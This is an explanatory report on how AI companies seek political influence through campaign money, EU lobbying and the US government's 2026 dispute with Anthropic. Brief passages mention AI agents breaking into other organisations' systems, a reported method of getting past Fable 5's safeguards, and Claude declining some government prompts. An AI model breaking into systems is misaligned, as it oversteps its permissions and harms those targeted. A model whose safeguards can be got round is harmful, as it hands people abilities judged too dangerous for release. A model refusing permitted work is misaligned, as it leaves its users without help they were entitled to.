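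Political scientists have found that donating to campaigns can help people get meetings with senior congressional officials. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), working with an advocacy group that wanted to discuss a bill with 191 congressional offices. Everyone who would attend had given to campaigns, but the group randomly chose whether to describe them to each office as local campaign donors or simply as constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their office knew the attendees were donors. Because the descriptions were assigned at random, the difference cannot come from donors already having friendlier representatives. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed anybody's position.

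Evidence that money changes votes is weaker. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or had the opposite effect to the one expected. Legislators' party, their own beliefs and their voters' preferences explained votes far better. If money reliably bought policy, companies with billions at stake would spend much more than they do. AI companies also spend little relative to what they have at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, and $79 million is about 0.004 per cent of their combined value.

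The studies in that review mostly looked at legally capped contributions and final votes. Super PACs became legal only in 2010. An industry may also influence a bill long before the final vote, and voting records would not show that influence. Richard Hall and Frank Wayman found in *Buying Time* (1990) that contributions were associated with more committee work by members who already agreed with the donor.

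Leading the Future may have supported so many candidates who were going to win anyway because it wanted access to them. In May, as Fox News reported, it backed Obernolte in his primary, shortly before he released the House draft on AI. Obernolte had favoured a national standard for years, so the support did not change his position, but it may have made him more willing to take the network's calls. Public First similarly spent more than $1.6 million supporting Foushee, one of the House Democrats' leaders on AI.

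Money spent on persuading voters seems to matter most in primaries. Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose in a general election. Most voters choose their party's candidate. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party and many are unknown, so an advertisement can tell voters something new. Leading the Future gave a similar reason for concentrating on primaries.

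Super PAC spending often failed to win primaries. AI and crypto groups lost frequently in the Illinois primaries in March, according to Fortune (2026). The groups' advertisements rarely mention the donors' policy goals. The Texas Tribune (2026) described spending of more than $2.8 million on at least seven Texas candidates, much of it on messages that did not mention AI. Candidates who win with such help have no mandate for the donors' policies, but they know who paid for the advertisements.

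### Winning seats and frightening legislators

A super PAC that loses most of its close races can still influence Congress if legislators who never face its advertisements avoid its issue for fear of them. In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan model an interest group that threatens to fund a candidate's opponent unless the candidate cooperates. If the candidate gives in, the group pays nothing, so publicly recorded contributions can be much smaller than the threats behind them. This would help explain why companies contribute so little.

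Leading the Future has enough money left to attack two or three candidates with campaigns as expensive as the one against Bores. The threat of an attack can affect many more people, because nobody knows who will be next. But the threat works only if politicians believe an attack will hurt them, and the 2026 results weakened that belief. Bores lost narrowly to someone with similar views, Rutinel and Wiener won, and Brown, whom Fairshake had helped to defeat in 2024, returned to the Senate. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now fear being on the wrong side of voters much more than they feared the industry's money.

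Deterrence is hard to measure because it results in bills never being introduced. Members' public actions show little sign of fear. Trahan made her bill stricter after the Bores race, and in November more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to Lau and colleagues. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor, who then publicly supported state AI laws that the donors opposed. Public First also ran advertisements for him. Republicans in Washington may behave differently, since many of them rely on the same donors for support that goes well beyond AI.

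### Gifts to the president

AI companies and their executives also gave money to President Trump's committees and causes. His 2025 inaugural committee raised about $239 million, more than twice the previous record. Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million, and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman gave $1 million personally. Later that year the White House published a list of donors to Trump's new ballroom. The list included Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia but did not show how much most of the donors had given.

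Apart from Musk's, the largest known gift from an executive at a frontier AI company was the $25 million that the Brockmans gave in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports Trump. Their $25 million for Leading the Future brings the sum to $50 million, which matches Politico's total. MAGA Inc. spent $471 million in 2026 and had $3.5 million left at the end of November, according to *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke*, an article in The National Memo, a partisan source, that cites the group's filing.

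Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections, including about $224 million for Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won most of the statewide races. His rocket, satellite and car businesses also depend on government decisions, so it would be wrong to count all of this as AI money.

Gifts to a president, like lobbying, probably matter most on decisions he can make alone, such as export licences. The Campaign Legal Center says the industry's early spending on Trump produced clear "returns" in influence over policy. The timing is suggestive, but Trump might well have made the same decisions without the money. The Brockmans gave months before the December 2025 order against state AI laws, but Sacks and other officials had been urging such an order for their own reasons.

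The administration's April 2025 block on exports of Nvidia's H20 chip does not fit a simple exchange of money for favorable policy. About a week earlier, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club where seats reportedly cost $1 million, and NPR had reported that officials had dropped their plan to restrict the chip.

Companies that do not donate may worry that officials will treat them worse. In a memo to staff that leaked in March 2026, Amodei wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not donated to Trump, whereas Brockman had. He later apologised for the memo's tone. Amodei was in the middle of a dispute with the Pentagon and had reason to favour this explanation, and officials had other grievances against the company. If other executives believe him, though, they will find it harder to refuse requests for donations.

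### What the Democratic majorities have promised

Democrats won 56 of the 100 Senate seats and, after a December recount, 260 of the 435 House seats. Several presented the result as a mandate against the industry's donors. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, said protecting jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires" must be a top priority. Senator Ed Markey said Congress would issue so many subpoenas that technology executives would have to plant new forests to supply the paper. Members and outside groups want investigations into how AI companies disclose safety incidents and how federal agencies use AI for surveillance.

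It is less clear who would do this work. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, did not rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it because it would take subjects away from their committees. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, had not said whether he supported a joint committee.

Democrats will find it harder to pass new laws than to investigate. Even if they all agree, a bill needs four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most legislation requires. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out the 60-vote requirement after the election. A donor who wants to stop regulation therefore needs the support of only 41 senators, fewer than the Republicans have. To override a veto by Trump, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 30 Republican representatives. Congress would also need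 60 Senate votes to override state laws. States may do more on their own, since Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more states.

The Democratic National Committee also presented a plan in November under which candidates for the party's 2028 presidential nomination may have to denounce certain advertisements by super PACs and nonprofits to take part in the party's debates. The rule would cover advertisements for or against Democratic primary candidates but not those about policy alone, which Build American AI and Public First Action can already run. Leading the Future has said that it will spend again in 2028.

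## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

Election money matters less in Brussels than in Washington. Voters do not elect the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces the rules on AI models, so a super PAC could not campaign to unseat a commissioner. Companies rely instead on meetings, written proposals and friendly national governments. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large companies, puts spending on EU lobbying by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than €35 million in 2025. Google, Meta and Microsoft alone reported spending nearly $49 million on lobbying in Washington that year.

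Some of this contact is easier to trace than in the United States, because senior Commission officials publish lists of their meetings with lobbyists, and journalists can request the Commission's notes. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 78 per cent of senior officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. Its earlier *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) put the share at 86 per cent. The lists do not show what anyone said, and they leave out national ministers, who decide much of EU law.

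The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use and applied most of its duties to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and are built into other companies' products. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then amended the proposal and agreed on a deal in December 2023.

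### What OpenAI asked for in 2022

Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, they were worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. Perrigo obtained the record through a freedom of information request and reported on it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). A Commission source told him that the company had not explained what good regulation would look like. In September OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper with specific requests.

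| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | The AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | No such default; model developers have separate duties |
| Drop an amendment that would make a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work | No such clause; a duty to label or mark AI content |
| Exempt minor uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions | Both fields are on the high-risk list, but systems that only assist a human decision are usually exempt |
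| Allow quick safety updates without a lengthy new assessment | No new assessment for certain changes planned in advance, much as in the 2021 proposal |

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for." She was referring to the version that Parliament approved in June 2023, but the final law also gave OpenAI most of what it had requested.

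It is less clear that OpenAI caused this. Google and Microsoft had already argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that use a model for high-risk purposes, so officials would have heard the argument anyway. They also had a practical reason to accept it. The same model can suggest recipes or rank job applicants, and the Act had classified systems by use from the beginning. OpenAI said it had written the paper at policymakers' request.

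The law also became stricter in a way OpenAI had not proposed in its paper. After the company released ChatGPT in November 2022, Parliament added duties for developers of "foundation models", including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material. A spokesperson told Perrigo that OpenAI supported the new category. But in May 2023 Altman said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, a warning he soon withdrew. That month he also proposed AI licences to the US Senate.

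### Mistral and the three governments

The duties that Parliament wanted to impose on foundation models nearly stopped the law. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed mandatory self-regulation without sanctions, according to Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site. Under EU voting rules, four governments that represent more than 35 per cent of the EU's population can block a law. These three represented nearly half, so they needed only one more government to block it.

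The company most closely associated with the French position was Mistral AI, a Paris start-up that was only months old and had 22 employees. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, who had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022. In office he had said "we need more regulation", even if that made Europe's rules different from America's. But in 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies said the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness.

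Corporate Europe Observatory reports that France's transparency authority had forbidden O to lobby his former government colleagues or to own shares in technology companies. It also cites reports that his Mistral shares had earned him €23 million, probably a paper gain since Mistral was a private company. A centrist senator, Catherine Morin-Desailly, accused O and Mistral of influencing the government to weaken the bill, according to PYMNTS. The digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, denied any wrongdoing and replied that the authority was responsible for preventing such conflicts. He rejected the suggestion that France was acting as a mouthpiece.

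Mistral had access to senior officials. Its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after the company began, and President Macron hosted them for dinner with another French start-up, Dust. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen Macron announce a matching position the next. Mistral wanted the law to regulate applications rather than models. It denied lobbying to block the rules, according to techcom.pages.dev's *France's Mistral dials up call for EU AI Act*, a garbled copy of a news report.

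In Germany the start-up Aleph Alpha made the same argument. It had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and the government adopted its position. But in April an internal economy ministry memo had already recommended that the ministry make itself "visible" in AI because of the media attention. Corporate Europe Observatory names no Italian company in a similar role, yet Italy took the same side. The governments probably already wanted European AI companies to succeed, and Mistral and Aleph Alpha gave them a specific objection to the law.

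The December deal followed 36 hours of negotiations. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when more than 10^25 computing operations were used to train them, must also test for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the models against cyberattack. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable".

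The episode fits what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture. The three governments had proposed self-regulation without sanctions but got binding duties backed by fines. Corporate Europe Observatory's claim that the start-ups and the large technology companies captured the process is therefore too strong. It bases that claim on negotiators having deleted most of the duties that Parliament had wanted, including checks on fundamental rights.

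Some critics suspected that Mistral had been lobbying for Microsoft. In February 2024 the two companies announced a partnership that included a €15 million investment, and MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that they had been negotiating while Mistral was lobbying on the AI Act. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to investigate. The overlap is weak evidence that Mistral was acting for Microsoft, because Mistral had its own reasons to want lighter rules. Microsoft would have benefited from Mistral's lobbying even without an arrangement.

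### Who drafted the code of practice

The Act describes the duties of model developers in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. According to Euronews (2025), the Commission appointed 13 experts to write the code, starting in September 2024, and about 1,000 people took part. In January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered the model developers.

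But the developers had better access. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the German group LobbyControl, found that the experts who chaired the working groups held separate workshops for model developers. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations took part in large online meetings where they could not unmute themselves. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and officials usually considered the top ten. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

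The investigation's strongest evidence concerns discrimination. In confidential papers to national governments, Google and Microsoft asked to make "large-scale, illegal discrimination" an optional risk for developers to consider. Their identical wording suggests either coordination or a shared source, such as a trade association. In the third draft, of March 2025, the experts moved discrimination to the optional list. They also replaced a duty to carry out copyright checks on third-party datasets with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them.

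The companies made their specific request before the decision, and the experts' second draft had taken the opposite position. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament protested, and Meyer (2025) reported that lawmakers who had shaped the Act feared the Commission was giving in to American companies and the Trump administration.

Other pressures could have produced some of these changes. The Commission had already promised to cut regulation. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that European rules could kill the AI industry. Trump had also threatened tariffs against governments that taxed or fined American technology companies. But these pressures explain a general softening better than they explain why discrimination in particular moved to the optional list.

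The Commission also hired three consultancies and research organisations to help run the process, all with business ties to model developers. One of them, Wavestone, had a contract to help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant. Insiders said the contractors organised meetings and summarised written comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, said that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest but could compromise the advice. The two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudswoman in June 2025, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

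The developers had leverage largely because the code was voluntary. If the main companies had refused to sign, the Commission would have spent almost a year on a document of little use, so it had a reason to keep them satisfied. In an opinion piece, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) say that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access as drafting neared its end. But the companies also had a reason to sign, because the law would bind them either way and the code offers an easier way to show that they comply.

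Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed the final code, which appeared on 10 July 2025. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta, which had called an earlier draft "regulatory overreach", refused to sign. Its refusal suggests that the code still contained commitments the company did not want to make. EPRS (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, lists five copyright measures, including a commitment by developers to respect copyright owners' refusals when collecting data from the web.

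### What the Omnibus law delayed

While the experts finished the code, much of European industry asked the Commission to postpone the Act. The Commission refused at first, but in November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Its AI part took effect on 27 July 2026. The table compares the law with earlier requests, most of them quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026).

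| Who asked | Request | Outcome in the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Pause the whole Act, including enforcement | No pause for the rules on models |
| CCIA, the technology trade group | Delay the Act until at least 12 months after guidance, codes or standards are ready | Delay for high-risk systems only |
| DigitalEurope, a trade group that includes the largest technology companies | Delay high-risk duties until at least 12 months after standards appear | Fixed delay, with no link to standards |
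| More than 45 business leaders, including those of Mistral and Black Forest Labs | Stop the clock on the Act for two years | Delays of 12 to 16 months for high-risk systems |

The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The duties of model developers kept their original start date of 2 August 2025, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

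The companies that train models got less from the delay than the many businesses that build AI into other products. The two groups overlap, since Google and Microsoft sell both models and finished systems. Mistral, which trains models, also signed the letter asking for a pause. Model developers may also gain indirectly. Civil society groups had complained that the code shifted responsibility for checking fundamental rights towards companies that build products on the models, and the Omnibus then postponed many of those companies' duties.

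The two campaign groups estimate that the digital industry's yearly EU lobbying spending rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million while the Commission prepared the changes. Their comparison shows that the Commission proposed much of what companies had requested, but not that the companies were responsible. Another possible reason for the changes is that technical standards were late, and businesses would have had to comply without them. Not all the requests came from AI developers. The campaign groups say that insurers, not technology companies, were probably decisive in a proposal on automated decisions in the same package.

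Legislators also changed the proposal. The Commission had wanted to link the delay to the readiness of standards, much as the trade groups had asked, but the final law sets fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). From December 2026, the law also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

### The first requests to developers

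On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections, and the Commission can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In extreme cases it can force a company to withdraw a model. Forty of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

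The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, who represents model developers in Europe, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had said that such requests would become mandatory in August, and developers risk fines for misleading answers, although the letters' title, "Simple request for information", makes them sound optional.

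Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One concerned the safety and security of advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the office's informal talks on compliance. By October the Commission was reviewing the replies and had not announced any breach or fine, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

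The letters followed a summer in which AI agents from several labs broke into other organisations' systems. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for developers to get their house in order and mentioned the power to recall models. These public threats suggest that the Commission does not simply serve the companies, but it had not yet used its strongest powers.

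Virkkunen said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). This may be a sensible use of a small staff, since the Commission gains little by demanding documents a company has already supplied. It could also mean that companies with good access are formally scrutinized less. The Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders cannot tell which developers it left out.

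## When the US government overruled a company: Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration used some of its strongest powers against Anthropic, while the European Commission has so far only threatened to use its own against AI developers. In February the administration tried to cut the company off from all government work, and in June it forced the company to take its two newest models offline. Officials captured by the industry would be unlikely to treat one of its largest companies this way, unless they were acting for that company's rivals.

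### Two limits on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, since 2024. The contract terms became public because Anthropic later sued. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts.

The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a special version of Anthropic's Claude model. Its usage policy allowed some uses that Anthropic forbids ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these limits. For two years officials did not treat the limits as a danger. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting,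 and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions without a human. He also argued that existing law was not written to address the surveillance AI makes possible, so a promise to obey the law would do little to limit it. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, which extended the demand to Anthropic's competitors.

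The dispute was mainly about who should decide. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, said that in a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but a commander might see this as a private company claiming a veto during a battle.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it still refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. These threats were contradictory, because the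 government would be calling Anthropic a security risk under the first and Claude essential to national defence under the second. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

### Three days in which the government cut ties

More than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but he gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The offices that handle federal purchasing and personnel cut off Claude the same day, and the Treasury followed on Monday.

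The formal justification came afterwards, on 2 March, when Michael wrote a four-page memo warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. The next day Hegseth signed designations under two laws. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The government could hurt Anthropic far more by regulating it than by no longer buying from it. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Most of the lost revenue would have come from other businesses that also sell to the government. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and a partner with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract moved its work for the Food and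 Drug Administration to a competing model.

### Two courts

Anthropic sued on 9 March in both San Francisco and Washington, because different courts review decisions under the two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's contractor ban and the designation under section 3252 of the defence code on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the separate designation under section 4713, a procurement law. The judges weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the military gets AI during the war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The rulings left Anthropic barred from Pentagon contracts but able to work for other agencies, as MeriTalk explained.

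On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Her evidence included Hegseth's accusation of "arrogance" and a memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown because the company was "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also found the technical case very weak. Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and government lawyers had stopped arguing that it could. The Pentagon's rules require its intelligence under secretary to assess the risk, but Michael had assessed it himself while negotiating the contract.

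The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Section 3252 concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while section 4713 covers "any person" who might sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Trump nominated both judges in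 the majority, but a Republican president also nominated Henderson, so party alone does not explain the split.

The rulings interpret the two laws in compatible ways but give different reasons for the Pentagon's action. Katsas attributed the designation to the contract dispute and noted that officials had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of public advocacy. Lin could answer that the contractual limits were also years old. Officials first mentioned a supply chain risk after newspapers reported the dispute, and they announced the punishment the day after Amodei's public refusal. Lin's account better explains the severity of the punishment. A buyer unhappy with a contract can buy elsewhere, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch. A contract dispute also does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude.

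On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach any government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The National Law Review similarly warned that, under the majority's reading, a software company that can cut off customers for not paying might also qualify as a risk. The administration replied on 18 November that the case raised no broad legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018.

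The table shows what became of each measure by late November 2026.

| Measure | What it would do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, threatened 24 February | Make Anthropic supply Claude without its two limits | Hegseth did not use it |
| Trump's order, 27 February | Stop all federal agencies from using Anthropic's products | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's contractor ban, 27 February | Stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic | Lin ruled it unlawful |
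| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | Exclude Anthropic from national security systems | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Section 4713 designation, 3 March | Remove Claude from Pentagon systems and from contractors' Pentagon work | In force; rehearing request pending |
| Export directive, 12 June | Deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lifted after about 18 days |

The courts have removed the measures that threatened most of Anthropic's revenue and left in place the one closest to an ordinary purchasing decision. The remaining measure can still reduce the use of Claude outside Pentagon work. The National Law Review points out that contractors with shared staff and software may drop Claude entirely, because they cannot easily tell which uses count as part of a federal contract.

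### The administration's defence

Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the April decision a "resounding victory for military readiness". In his view, command of the military belongs to the president and the Pentagon, not to technology companies. Michael made a more practical argument on CNBC on 20 November, complaining that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which are much of what the Pentagon and its suppliers do, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the court record shows that by early 2026 Anthropic had reduced its demands to two, and neither would prevent a weapons maker from using Claude for most engineering work.

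Katsas and his colleague Neomi Rao gave the government a better argument at the hearing in May. Rao called AI models "a fundamental black box", and Katsas said the concern remained that Claude might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A military that depends on a model needs to know whether it will refuse an order, and that depends partly on the supplier's values. The majority also cited past refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude would not answer some of its prompts, although the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic fixed the problem.

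Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which Trump's allies founded, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington. After Lin's ruling, Thayer (2026) wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

These arguments justify buying from another company, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but not Hegseth's attempt to keep contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The "black box" argument would also apply equally to any other company's model, since government lawyers conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect.

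### What OpenAI and other rivals gained

Hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply it with AI. Altman said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, which sounds close to what Anthropic had wanted. In the memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". If Altman was right, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic, whereas Amodei's account implies that OpenAI won the work by giving way on those limits.

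Anthropic kept its wider market despite OpenAI's gain. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the most any company had raised in a stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

It is plausible that rivals influenced the choice of Anthropic as a target, given the Brockmans' gift to Trump's super PAC and Sacks's attacks on Anthropic since October 2025, but no published document shows a rival asking for the designation. The choice can be explained without OpenAI's involvement, because the "any lawful use" rule applied to every supplier and Hegseth told Amodei that the others had never raised such concerns.

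Many employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting it in a personal capacity. Dean Ball, who joined OpenAI that summer, also signed a brief for Anthropic. Four technology trade groups, including the CCIA, filed another. Their support partly reflects self-interest, because contractors feared similar treatment and Google, a CCIA member, has invested in Anthropic.

Rivals mattered mainly because they gave the government an alternative to Anthropic. Hegseth could threaten the company because he had "many other vendors to choose from". With only one capable supplier, the government would have had to accept the two limits or try to force the supplier to drop them.

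AI companies were hiring former officials before this dispute, though the dispute may have increased the hiring. OpenAI had hired two former defence officials in 2024, and Anthropic's best-known Republican recruit, Chris Liddell, joined its board in February 2026, before or during the final confrontation. Some analysts think the dispute caused the 2026 hiring, and a company that has watched the government hurt a competitor within a day does have good reason to want staff who understand the Pentagon.

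### The halt to Fable 5 and Mythos 5

By April other officials were working with Anthropic again. The company had built Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and gave government partners access to it. According to news reports, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it. On 17 April Amodei held talks at the White House that Anthropic described as productive. In May Michael told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle.

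In the second week of June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 adds safeguards to the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected customers could use. At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. The directive covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality.

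*Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026), citing the company's statement, reported that the letter invoked national security without explaining the concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government believed somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Officials had described one method to the company, only verbally, which involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that applying this standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

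Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial reason to make the problem sound small. The concern had some basis, because anyone who defeated Fable's safeguards might gain abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. But a ban on foreigners was a poor remedy, since an American criminal could have used the same method. The directive worked only because Anthropic withdrew the models completely. Export law may have been the quickest tool, since Congress had not passed a law letting officials recall a model.

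The Commerce Department lifted the controls after about 18 days, and Anthropic restored access by 1 July. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department still had not told the company why it had imposed them. Without a stated reason, outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic fixed a fault, made a concession or waited until officials were no longer alarmed.

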